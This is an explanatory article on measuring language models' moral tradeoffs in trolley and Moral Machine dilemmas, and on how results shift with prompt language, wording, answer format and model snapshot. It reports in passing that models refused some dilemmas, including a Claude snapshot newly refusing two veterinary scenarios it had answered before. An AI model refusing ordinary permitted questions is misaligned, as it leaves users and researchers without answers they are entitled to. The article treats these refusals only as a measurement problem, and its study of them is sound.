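# How language models' moral tradeoffs change with the prompt language and the model version

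## What a moral tradeoff is and how it is measured in a language model

A moral tradeoff is a choice that requires giving up one morally relevant good to secure another. Philosophers have long studied such choices through the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Researchers now put similar questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from huge collections of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages on such dilemmas. In one, a self-driving car whose brakes have failed is about to kill either a boy or an elderly man.

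A model's answer to the same dilemma can change with the prompt language and the model version. Jin and colleagues found that most of the 19 models showed different patterns of choice in different languages. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) tested 52 models on car-crash dilemmas. One version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly saved passengers at the expense of pedestrians, and a later version mostly did the reverse. A statement such as "this model favours the young" is therefore incomplete without the prompt language and the model version.

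"Preference" here means a regularity in a model's answers. The term doesn't imply that the model wants anything. A written answer is also weak evidence of what the same model would do if it controlled a real car.

### From single answers to a number

Researchers give the model a forced choice, a question that allows only two answers, and repeat it many times with different details because a single answer could be a fluke. Models often decline to say whose life counts for more, so researchers restrict how the model can respond. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, asked for either "Case 1" or "Case 2". Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, told the model that it was a self-driving car and must type only "1" or "2". Jin and colleagues began the answer with an unfinished sentence about whom the car should save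 and had the model complete it. They also ran each dilemma in both orders, with the boy first and then with the elderly man first, so that any tendency to pick the first option would cancel out.

The simplest summary of the results is a preference share, the percentage of trials in which a model picks one side of a tradeoff. A model that saves the younger party in 75 of 100 dilemmas has a share of 75% for the young. A share of 50% means the model leans neither way. Jin and colleagues use six such shares to describe each model: humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the elderly, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, had a share of 100% for humans over pets.

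A share can mislead when dilemmas differ in several respects at once. If the boys in a set of dilemmas crossed on a green light more often than the elderly men did, a high share for the young might reflect the traffic light rather than age. The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, separates the effect of each attribute. The researcher varies the attributes at random and independently where the scenario allows, then calculates how much the probability of being spared changes when one attribute changes, averaged over all the others. An AMCE of +0.5 for age means that young characters are 50 percentage points more likely to survive than elderly ones. A negative value means that elderly characters are more likely to survive.

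For a two-way contrast, shares and AMCEs convert into each other. Suppose one side is always young and the other always old. Exactly one side survives, so if the young survive in a share *s* of the trials, the old survive in 1 − *s*. The AMCE is the difference between the two, *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1. Solving for the share gives:

share = (1 + AMCE) / 2

An AMCE of +0.7 therefore corresponds to a share of 85%, and an AMCE of −0.7 to a share of 15%. Each change of 0.1 in the AMCE changes the share by five percentage points, which is easy to forget when comparing a study that reports AMCEs with one that reports shares.

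The formula fails if some dilemmas compare groups that do not differ on the attribute being measured. When both groups are young, one young group lives and the other dies whatever the model's preference about age, so the average moves towards zero. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the human study on which the model tests are based, excluded such pairs from its main results partly for this reason. Its supplement estimates that including them at equal weight would have halved the effects of five attributes, even though respondents' preferences would have been the same.

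An AMCE also rests on assumptions that may be less likely to hold for a model than for a person. Awad and colleagues list two of them: that an answer does not depend on the dilemmas that came before it, or on which option comes first. Vida and colleagues randomised the order, but they gave the model 13 dilemmas in a single conversation, where the earlier ones stayed in view and an early answer could have influenced a later one.

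Neither measure shows how much more a model values one good than another. A model that always saves one boy rather than one elderly man might give up the boy to save two elderly men, or only to save twenty. The exchange rate is the number of units of one good that a model treats as equal in value to one unit of another. To estimate it, researchers have to vary the quantities on both sides and fit a rate to the model's choices.

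### The human experiment behind the model tests

Most of these dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues opened in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. A session had 13 dilemmas, two on each of six character attributes (species, number, age, fitness, social status and gender) and one generated entirely at random. The dilemmas also varied in whether the car had to swerve, whether the characters at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site drew its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, was available in ten languages and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

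The strongest human preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The table lists all nine attributes with the sign convention that Takemoto adopted for models. The values for age and intervention come from Awad and colleagues. The rest are the rounded human values that bin Ahmad and Takemoto use for comparison, given as a range where their rounding varies. The last column applies the conversion above.

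| Attribute | A positive AMCE means sparing | Human AMCE | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | humans over pets | 0.6 | 80% |
| Number | more over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | 80–85% |
| Age | young over elderly | 0.49 | about 75% |
| Law | lawful over unlawful | 0.3–0.4 | 65–70% |
| Social status | higher over lower | 0.3 | 65% |
| Fitness | fit over less fit | 0.2 | 60% |
| Gender | women over men | 0.1 | 55% |
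| Relation to the car | pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 55% |
| Intervention | those whom staying on course would spare | 0.06 | 53% |

"Young" in the table means "younger". The site paired children with the elderly, as with the boy and the elderly man, but it also paired children with adults and adults with the elderly, so the age figure combines all three comparisons.

Awad and colleagues also sorted 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The same clusters appeared among visitors who saw only the pictures and never opened the written descriptions, which suggests that the wording in each language did not cause them. A model has no country, so researchers often use the language of the question as a rough substitute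 for culture. For example, Vida and colleagues assigned each of their ten languages to a cluster, and Spanish was the only Southern one, although Spain itself falls in the Western cluster in the human data.

The human data also have limits. Visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues caution that they may not represent their countries. Every outcome was certain, unlike in a real crash. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) makes a more basic objection, that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the trolley-type design. Its own studies with a revised design challenge the idea that people want this. The same objection applies to models, because a forced choice doesn't let them compromise or decline to discriminate. One way to check is to add options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) did this with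 human participants, offering two answers in one experiment and four in the other. The Moral Machine is less useful for judging how a model ought to answer, but it can still detect change. If two copies of a model give opposite answers to the same flawed question, they differ in some way that affects their answers.

### Snapshots, general names and releases

A snapshot is a dated copy of a model that is supposed to stay fixed. Takemoto tested gpt-4-0613, the copy of GPT-4 from June 13, 2023. The provider can point a general name, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, at newer copies, so the same request sent months apart may reach two different models. Researchers can avoid this problem with an open-weight model, whose files the developer publishes, by keeping the files, as Takemoto did with Meta's Llama 2. A release is any new model or snapshot that a developer publishes as the successor of an earlier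 one, even if only the number at the end of the name changes.

Two results for GPT-3.5 show why studies need to record the exact model snapshot. Takemoto, using the June 2023 snapshot, found that the model tended to spare the larger group. Vida and colleagues, who give only the model's general name, found that it tended to spare the smaller one. They suspect that the prompt wording caused the difference, because Takemoto asked which case was "better for autonomous driving" and they gave no such hint, but they did not test this. The two studies also differed in how they described the scenarios, in the model's settings, and possibly in the snapshot. The published results alone don't show how much each difference contributed.

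### Four kinds of change

The word "instability" can refer to four different things, and an auditor would respond to each in a different way.

The most striking change is a reversed preference in Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its AMCE for pedestrians over passengers was −0.7 in the preview and version 001, but +0.7 in version 002. This means the share of dilemmas in which the model saved the pedestrians rose from 15% to 85%.

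A model's preference can change in strength while its direction stays the same. Earlier versions of GPT-3.5 had an AMCE of 0.7 for humans over pets and later ones had 0.2, which means the share of choices favoring humans fell from 85% to 60%. A test that recorded only which side the model favored would have missed this change. It would also exaggerate small movements around the midpoint, because it would count a drift from 51% to 49% as a reversal. Neither kind of change is inevitable, since bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that the GPT-4 snapshots from March 2023 to January 2024 kept much the same preferences at much the same strength.

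Refusal rates can change too, and they can distort the other figures. Llama 2 7B gave Takemoto a usable answer in about 80% of scenarios. It gave Vida and colleagues none, which they attribute to using the Moral Machine's original descriptions instead of Takemoto's. Failure rates also varied greatly by language. Vida and colleagues had to discard 38% of sessions in Arabic and 1% in English. Some of these failures were blocked prompts, and others were format errors, such as a Chinese character where the instructions required a digit. These percentages overstate how often individual answers failed, because one bad answer invalidated a whole session of 13. A model that failed at random on between 3% and 4% of its answers would lose about 38% of its sessions.

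Researchers usually compute preferences from the valid answers only, which can distort the result when the missing answers differ from the rest, as they often do. Jin and colleagues report that models gave definite answers about species and numbers of lives but avoided answering about gender, and that refusals rose from 12.1% in GPT-3 to much higher rates in newer models. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 dilemmas in English about whether to save a boy or an elderly man, and saves the boy in 80. In another language, it refuses 38 of those 80 and answers the rest as before. It now saves the boy in 42 of 62 valid answers, or 68%. This 12-point drop looks like a weaker preference for the boy, although the model never switched from the boy to the elderly man.

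Random variation is the change in results when the question and the model stay the same. Part of it arises because the model normally picks each word partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much, and Jin and colleagues and Vida and colleagues both set it to zero to suppress this variation. Another part comes from the finite number of trials. In 100 independent trials, a model with no preference between two options will often choose one of them anywhere between 40% and 60% of the time. With 10,000 trials, the range narrows to about 49% to 51%. These margins double on the AMCE scale. Three of the smaller models that Vida and colleagues tested, two from the MPT family and one from the Falcon family, showed no significant preferences in any language, and their answers looked random. If such a model appears to favour the boy in German and the elderly man in Korean, the difference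 comes from random variation rather than the language.

### Why a difference needs a noise floor

The noise floor is how much measured answers differ when nothing of interest has changed. Suppose a model saves the boy in 70% of trials in German and 62% in Swahili. This eight-point gap deserves an explanation if two runs of the German questions typically differ by one point, but not if they typically differ by nine. Readers therefore need to know the noise floor to interpret the gap.

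The right baseline for judging a difference in answers depends on the comparison. For two releases, sending identical prompts twice to each snapshot is a reasonable start. For two languages, this baseline is too lenient, because a translation also rewords the prompt, and rewording within one language already changes some answers. When Jin and colleagues paraphrased their prompts five ways, about a quarter of the dilemmas did not get the same answer on at least four of the five versions. A language effect should therefore be compared with the spread among paraphrases in a single language. This comparison is still needed at temperature zero, because the answer a model repeats can depend on incidental wording.

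A swing of 70 points, like the one in Gemini 1.5 Flash, is far too large to be sampling error in a test of 10,000 scenarios. Gaps of a few points between languages need more care, especially in studies that make many comparisons. Measuring six shares in each of 107 languages gives 642 figures for a single model, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 32 of them even if language had no effect.

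## How much answers move when the language and the model name stay the same

A model's answer to a dilemma can change even when the prompt language and model name stay the same. Researchers have measured how much answers change when they repeat a prompt, alter its wording or format, or send it again weeks later under the same model name. Their results give a rough estimate of this background variation.

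### Sending the same prompt again

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The dilemmas include sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing money and helping someone to die. Each is a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following the rule. Huang sent about 1.35 million prompts, each in a fresh conversation and at a temperature of 1, which leaves the normal amount of randomness in the answers.

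Huang later resent 920 of the prompts word for word to three of the models, sending each prompt several times. All three models can write out their reasoning before answering, but they ran without it in this test.

| Model | Time between runs | Pairs with two usable answers | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | four weeks | 2,981 of 3,680 | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | two weeks | 5,440 of 7,360 | 98.8% |
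| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 of 6,518 | 85.6% |

Time does not seem to explain Luna's lower figure. The small group of 126 pairs about three days apart agreed 82.5% of the time, and the pairs about two weeks apart agreed 85.7%. Luna, an OpenAI model, was less consistent from one call to the next. All three percentages leave out pairs with at least one unusable answer, which make up between 19% and 26% of the total, so a prompt that drew a usable answer in one run and an unusable one in the next does not count as a disagreement.

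Models that behave very differently can have the same agreement rate. If a model picks one option with probability *p* every time, two independent answers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 85.6% when *p* is about 92%, so Luna could have a strong but imperfect preference on every prompt. It could also give a fixed answer to 71% of the prompts and choose at random between the two options on the other 29%, since two random choices agree half the time. In the second case, an auditor would want to know which prompts get random answers, because those verdicts would carry no information.

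Many individual answers flipped, but the averages hardly changed. Luna's average lean between the two courses of action changed by 0.001 on a scale from −1 to +1, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to +0.026. The two Claude models' averages changed by 0.007 and 0.002. Flips in opposite directions cancel out over many dilemmas, but they may not cancel out within a single dilemma. On one dilemma, one of Huang's measures of inconsistency changed by 0.17 between Luna's two runs with identical prompts.

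The noise floor therefore depends on whether a study counts flips on individual dilemmas or compares averages over a large set of them. Going by these three models, repetition alone should produce a flip rate somewhere between 1% and 14%. Researchers can treat much smaller differences between averages as real.

### How often people change their answers

People are not perfectly consistent either. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked more than 400 people, over three to five sessions each, to choose between pairs of hypothetical patients who needed a kidney. A 2025 version of the paper lists six scenarios that came up twice in every session. In one, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10. But B had waited seven years for a kidney and A only one, B had two dependents and A had none, and A had committed two serious crimes.

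On average, people changed their answer to a repeated scenario around 6–20% of the time. The two Claude models changed theirs less often, and Luna's 14% falls within the human range. The comparison is loose because nobody gave the same questions to both the people and the models. The patients differed on up to eight features, which often favored different patients, and harder choices probably produce more changes of mind.

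A person may also have a good reason to change an answer. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in someone's moral reasoning from changes caused by inattention or cognitive bias. This distinction has no obvious counterpart in Huang's repeated prompts, because each one opened a new conversation in which the model had no access to the earlier ones.

Keswani and colleagues fitted simple decision models to each person's choices. Several people's fitted models shifted significantly between sessions, and predictions of their choices grew less accurate over time. Claims that a language model departs from human preferences are therefore somewhat uncertain, partly because measurements of human preferences also vary.

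### Wording, order and answer format

Someone who approves of an action should say "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?" Language models often give the same answer to both questions, a pattern known as yes-no bias. If a model says "no" to both, an auditor who asks only one will record a clear verdict that the model's answer to the other would contradict.

The bias is hard to diagnose because a "yes" endorses what the question proposes but is also a particular word in a particular place on the page. Huang varied these features separately to split each answer into four parts.

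| Part | What it is | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | a lean towards one of the two courses of action | find what stays the same when "approve" becomes "oppose" |
| Position | a pull towards the option printed first or last | swap "yes or no" for "no or yes" |
| Word | a pull towards the word "yes" or the word "no" | switch "approve" and "oppose", and average over both print orders |
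| Verdict | a pull towards affirming whatever the question proposes | replace "yes" and "no" with labels such as A and B, and swap which label means which |

A hypothetical example shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" in 40% of trials and "yes" to "Do you oppose?" in 20%. Let *p*₊ be the probability that it backs the action when "yes" is the answer that backs it, which is 0.4. Let *p*₋ be the probability that it backs the action when "no" is the answer that backs it. The model says "no" to the second question in 80% of trials, so *p*₋ is 0.8. Then:

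stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 = +0.2

pull towards "yes" = *p*₊ − *p*₋ = −0.4

Both numbers range from −1 to +1. This model slightly favours the action but also has a separate tendency to answer "no". An auditor who asked only whether it approved would see 60% disapproval and wrongly conclude that the model opposes the action.

Swapping the printed order of "yes" and "no" further splits the pull into a word part and a position part. If the pull is −0.4 with "yes" first and −0.2 with "no" first, the word part is the average, −0.3. Subtracting the second value from the first and halving the result gives the position part, −0.1, where a negative value means a pull towards the option printed last.

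Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest pull of this kind, at −0.91 with "yes" printed first. This means the model answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question asked if it approved or if it opposed. Of the −0.91, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. The model's verdict part was close to zero.

GPT-5.6 Luna showed the reverse pattern. With "yes" and "no" as the answers, its pull was −0.08, which Huang could not distinguish from zero, so Luna would have passed a standard check with flipped questions. With the labels A and B, its verdict part was +0.42. Luna affirmed what the question proposed in about 71% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from a model without such a pull.

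This result depends on how the question is flipped. Huang also tested rewriting the whole question to ask about one course of action and then the other, instead of switching "approve" to "oppose". Luna's verdict part fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is not distinguishable from zero, and Luna instead showed a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no". The size and even the kind of a bias depend on both the model and the set of questions, so +0.42 is not a fixed property of Luna.

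Written reasoning reduces these pulls in some models but doesn't remove them. Sonnet 4.5's pull shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 with a reasoning budget. Luna's verdict part fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at the highest reasoning effort Huang tested. The newest models did not consistently have the smallest pulls, although Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort had only small pulls of every kind.

### Close dilemmas move the most

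A pull towards "no" makes little difference when a model strongly favours one course of action, and a great deal when the two are nearly tied. Huang describes this with a logistic curve, which turns a stance into a probability:

*p*₊ = σ((θ + *m*) / *s*) and *p*₋ = σ((θ − *m*) / *s*)

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, *m* is the strength of the pull, and *s* is how gradually the verdict changes as the stance changes. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. If *m* and *s* are both 0.2, then on a tied dilemma (θ = 0) the model backs the action 73% of the time under one form of the question and 27% under the other. When θ = 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%.

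The formula had mixed success in a test on ten new dilemmas. Before decoding any of Haiku 4.5's yes-or-no answers to them, Huang predicted an average word pull of −0.44 and position pull of −0.37. The observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. But the formula predicted the results for individual dilemmas poorly, and for the position pull, the average from the old dilemmas would have been a more accurate prediction.

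Almost any change, including a translation or a new model release, will flip many answers in a set of close dilemmas and few in a set of easy ones. Two studies that compare languages or releases may therefore report different flip rates only because one used a larger share of close dilemmas.

### Wording against chance

To compare the effects of wording and chance, Huang had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 versions of the question and repeating each several times. The versions varied the scale, its direction, the course of action being judged and the key word ("acceptable", "right" or "should"). In the median model configuration, chance accounted for 9.8% of the variation across versions, and the form of the question accounted for the rest. The key word mattered most, while using a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 made almost no difference.

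Repeating one prompt more times therefore cannot remove most of the uncertainty, since it only makes the estimate for that wording more precise. Setting the temperature to zero has the same limitation because it suppresses only sampling randomness, the smaller source of variation.

The ratings also show considerable stability. On a scale from −1 to +1, a model's rating of a dilemma typically varied by about 0.14 between differently worded versions, while its ratings of different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35. The models also stated decisions in their own words, with no labels or options to pick from, and a second model classified each decision. These decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. Wording adds noise, but researchers can still measure which way a model leans if they ask in enough different ways.

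### The Moral Machine under small edits

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reached a harsher conclusion about an earlier generation of models. They repeated Takemoto's version of the Moral Machine, then made small edits to the prompt that left the dilemmas unchanged. In some versions they swapped the two labels or the order of the scenarios. In others they put a double bar between the instructions and the dilemma, asked which case was "better for you", or told the model never to start its response with "I". They tested each edit with the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" and again with "(A)" and "(B)", which made 16 versions including the original.

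| Model | Answers changed, "Case" labels | Answers changed, letter labels | Same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.6% |

The two middle columns show averages over the edits. In Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four, a new separator changed about 11% of answers, and swapping the labels changed 37%. Jin and colleagues' paraphrases also changed some answers.

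One edited prompt, which used letter labels, changed 97% of Llama 2 7B's valid answers. Guessing between two options would change only about 50%, so it cannot explain a rate this high. The model had mostly chosen "Case 1" under the original prompt and always chose "(B)" under the edited one, so its answers followed the labels and had little to do with who would die.

Oh and Demberg also found a flaw in how Takemoto's program generated the dilemmas. "Case 1" saved the larger group about three times as often as "Case 2" did. By the conversion formula for AMCEs, a model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to favour larger groups with an AMCE of about +0.5. In dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, each side always had the same label. When Oh and Demberg balanced the design, the two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" in 96% and 99% of dilemmas.

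This flaw may affect the most striking result about model versions, the reversal in Gemini 1.5 Flash. If bin Ahmad and Takemoto's scenarios kept the original layout, a model that merely switched from choosing one label to choosing the other would have produced the same reversal.

The change rates probably overstate the effect of the edits. Oh and Demberg sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, and their comparison doesn't include a repeat of the original prompt, so some of the 11% change rate with a new separator may be due to chance. If Llama 3.1 70B's answers to a repeated prompt changed as often as Luna's did, chance could account for all of it.

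Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models "cannot be upheld". This is convincing for the small models but less so for the larger ones. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had consistent preferences on several attributes after the dilemmas were balanced, although many of these preferences differed from Takemoto's results. Oh and Demberg made their small edits only to the prompts for open models, so they did not show that GPT-4's preferences would also collapse. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. Strong preferences changed less than weak ones when prompts were reworded, which is consistent with answers changing most on close dilemmas.

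Oh and Demberg also gave the models choices in which one option killed people and the other spared them, and they report high accuracy across versions of the prompt. The instability appeared when the models had to weigh one group of lives against another, so a simple failure to follow the instructions does not explain the results.

Surveys of cultural values have a similar problem. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined studies that use survey answers to judge which culture a model resembles. They tested three assumptions behind such studies:

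- that the resemblance belongs to the model and is not a product of the test design;
- that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement with it on others;
- that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

Khan and colleagues report significant limitations in these methods and call for systematic robustness checks. For comparisons between prompt languages, the most important assumption is that the prompt's format doesn't change which culture a model seems to resemble. If it can, a difference between the model's English and Japanese answers is weak evidence of a cultural difference until researchers have tried other formats within each language.

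### Changes behind a fixed model name

Recording the exact snapshot protects a study against some changes, but perhaps not all. The identifier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 contains no date, but its developer, Anthropic, documents it as a fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration do not change. The software that routes requests, runs safety filters and controls how the model samples words can still change. Anthropic describes the effects of such changes as "minor differences".

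Huang compared Sonnet 4.6's answers from June and August 2026, using 768 matched trials sent through the same software. Over about seven weeks, the measured effect of option order on the answers roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of flipping the question stayed at −0.273. A single summary score could easily have hidden the fact that only one of these effects changed.

When Huang requested a low level of reasoning, the share of trials in which the model wrote any reasoning fell from 59% in June to zero in August. Over the same period, the model also began refusing two veterinary dilemmas it had previously answered. Huang could not identify the cause of any of these changes and found no announcement of them.

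The evidence for the halving comes from only 11 matched groups of trials, although two larger comparisons found similar drops of between 41% and 48%. These figures describe a response habit and don't show that Sonnet 4.6's moral preferences changed. Changes in response habits could still affect a measurement of those preferences, because new refusals remove dilemmas from the average and less reasoning can strengthen the pulls towards particular words and positions.

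Answers can also depend on how a prompt reaches the model. Some researchers send their questions through command-line coding programs, which add text of their own. Huang found that Claude's program by default added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering and descriptions of 30 tools. The differences between answers collected through such programs and answers collected directly varied widely by model. The share of usable answers differed by 41 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 and by 0.2 points for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash's stance differed by an average of 0.34 per dilemma. The two sets of answers also came from different dates, so the added text may not explain the whole difference.

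### Did a GPT-4o snapshot change within a month?

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) measured how much practice on one kind of task changed the mix of answering styles that a program settled on for another kind. The experiment did not involve moral choices. The program tried 11 styles, such as working step by step or using analogies, GPT-4o judged the results, and the program then used the winning styles more often. A value of 0 means that the earlier practice had no effect on the mix, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as a strong effect.

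In May 2026, eight runs with the GPT-4o snapshot dated August 6, 2024 averaged 1.18. In June, eight more runs with the same snapshot all gave exactly 0. Liu writes that the "only plausible explanation is a silent model update". The statistical tests leave no serious doubt that the two batches differ, but they cannot show why.

Liu's later results count against this explanation. On June 27, runs with the same snapshot again produced strong values of around 1. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot between May and June, it would have had to undo the change by June 27 or apply it to only some users.

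Liu sent the May and earlier June batches through api2d, a proxy between the experiment and OpenAI, and the June 27 runs through a service called DMXAPI. The proxy could have passed the earlier June requests to another model, or returned faulty responses, without any change by OpenAI. Liu treats the June 27 runs as proof that the strong values were not an artefact of the proxy. They do support the May result, but they make the earlier June zeros look more like a problem with the proxy or with that batch. It is also unclear whether the June 27 runs used OpenAI's official interface, because the paper describes them as an official replication in one place and lists such a replication as missing in another.

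The zeros are suspicious because the program chose its styles at random and adjusted their weights after each comparison, so two separately trained mixes would almost never match exactly. In eight runs, the mixes matched perfectly in both directions, which suggests that the weights may not have been updating. This could happen if the requests to the judge had failed. Liu does not report failed requests in the June batch, but the paper excludes another GPT-4o run as a "data artifact" because its accuracy and its measure of uneven weights were both exactly zero.

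A silent update is one of several possible explanations, but not the best supported. Sending the same prompts through the proxy and OpenAI's own interface on the same day in June would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

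## Trolley dilemmas put to models in more than a hundred languages

Jin and colleagues put a set of dilemmas called MultiTP (Multilingual Trolley Problems) to 19 models in 107 languages. In one example, a GPT model had to choose between a boy and an elderly man. It saved the boy in German and Swahili, citing his youth, but saved the elderly man in Chinese, citing his experience and greater contribution to society. Jin and colleagues used thousands of such choices to calculate how often the models favored one group over another, then compared the results across languages.

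### How the test works

A program combined characters into 460 short English dilemmas. Most vary only one of the six attributes the study measures. For example, a dilemma about age might set two girls against two elderly women, keeping number and gender the same. The rest put equal numbers of random characters on each side. Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. Each dilemma appeared in 107 languages with its options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 questions.

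The wording deliberately differs from that of the original Moral Machine. In an earlier version of the study, *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2024) found that models tended to choose "swerving" over "keeping going" regardless of who would die. The team therefore dropped both terms and listed the two groups as bullet points.

The 107 language entries include Chinese in two scripts and Hebrew twice, under an old and a new language code. They also include Latin and Esperanto, which the study's list of countries and languages doesn't assign to any country. The models range from small open-weight ones such as Gemma 2 2B to the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

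The study compares the models' answers in each language with Moral Machine answers from the countries where people speak it. This comparison is loose because the website existed in only ten languages. For most of the 107 languages, the human figures therefore come from people who took the test in another language.

### What the misalignment score rewards

For each language, a model has six preference shares, which run from 0 to 1. The misalignment score is the distance between these six numbers and the six human ones:

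misalignment = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₆ − *h*₆)²]

Here *m* is the model's share and *h* is the human share for the same attribute. A score of 0 means identical shares. The maximum, √6 or about 2.45, would require the model and human shares to be at opposite extremes on all six attributes. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest overall score, 0.55. GPT-4 had 0.81, and GPT-4o Mini had the highest, 1.45. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish.

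A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model shares human preferences, because the score favours moderate shares, whatever produces them. Against the worldwide human shares from the Moral Machine, a model that chose by coin toss would score about 0.53. A model that always took the side most people prefer would score about 0.79, because its shares would be more extreme than the human ones. A model that handles a language poorly and answers at random in it can therefore look better aligned there than in a language where it consistently chooses the majority's side.

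Vida and colleagues had this problem with a similar measure, the typical gap between a model's AMCEs and the human ones. The three models whose answers looked random had gaps of 0.32 to 0.34, smaller than those of GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.39), Llama 3 8B (0.37) and Llama 3 70B (0.67), which all had some preferences. Vida and colleagues warn that the low figures do not indicate human-like preferences.

Misalignment also depends on the human answers, which differ between languages. A model that made the same choices in Chinese and English would still get different scores if Chinese and English speakers disagreed. The gap between 0.38 and 0.58 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that Llama's choices changed.

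The study has a separate measure for that, called language sensitivity. It runs from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE, a Microsoft model, to 24.7 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The paper defines it in two ways that can give very different results. The text describes it as the spread of the misalignment scores across languages, but the formula uses the preference vectors. For example, a model might save the young 95% of the time in one language and 55% in another, while speakers of both languages save them 75% of the time. The model's distance from the human share is 20 points in both languages, so the misalignment scores have no spread, although the preference differs by 40 points.

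The formula's definition of sensitivity is more useful for detecting a change in moral tradeoffs. If the study used that definition and the unit is percentage points, a model's shares typically differed from their average across languages by about 15 to 25 points. Because there are two definitions, the figures are safer for ranking models than for stating how far any preference moved. Models with higher sensitivity also tended to have higher misalignment, but the correlation of 0.43 across 19 models could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

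### Which languages group together

Jin and colleagues also grouped the languages by the preferences that a model showed in them. For Llama 3.1 70B, this produced four clusters.

| Cluster | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | Dutch, Hausa, Somali, Tamil, Xhosa |
| B | 32 | German, Spanish, Russian, Swahili, Croatian |
| C | 33 | English, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Serbian |
| D | 17 | Hungarian, Thai, Kazakh, Yiddish, Zulu |

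These clusters don't seem to follow culture or language family. Serbian and Croatian are mutually intelligible but fall in different clusters, as do the closely related Zulu and Xhosa. English and Chinese share a cluster, which fits the suspicion that part of the difference between their misalignment scores comes from the human answers. However, the clusters are coarse and could hide smaller differences.

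The language groups also differ between models. Based on GPT-4's answers, English and Chinese fall into different groups, and Spanish is grouped with only Cebuano, Latin and Tajik. If models learned the values of each language's speakers from text in that language, the groups should be similar across models.

The duplicate Hebrew entry is an accidental check on noise. Both entries fall in the same cluster for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4, but in different clusters for GPT-3. GPT-3 was also the least consistent model when the two options were swapped, keeping its answer 87.1% of the time, compared with at least 94.1% for the other 18 models. Google Translate might have worded the two Hebrew versions differently, but that would not be a difference between languages either. For GPT-3, at least, a change of cluster is therefore weak evidence that the language mattered.

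The number of people who speak a language did not predict misalignment. Across the 19 models, the correlation ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, so speaker numbers explain less than 1% of the variation in any model's misalignment. An earlier version of the study reported "language inequality", with GPT-4 closer to human preferences in English, Korean, Hungarian and Chinese than in Hindi and Somali. The published version finds no strong evidence of such inequality.

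The null result doesn't show that models handle small languages well. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text in a language a model was trained on. Dutch, for example, has fewer speakers than Hausa but far more text online. Random answers also get low misalignment scores, so a model that understands a small language poorly won't necessarily score worse in it.

### How much could come from wording, translation or refusals

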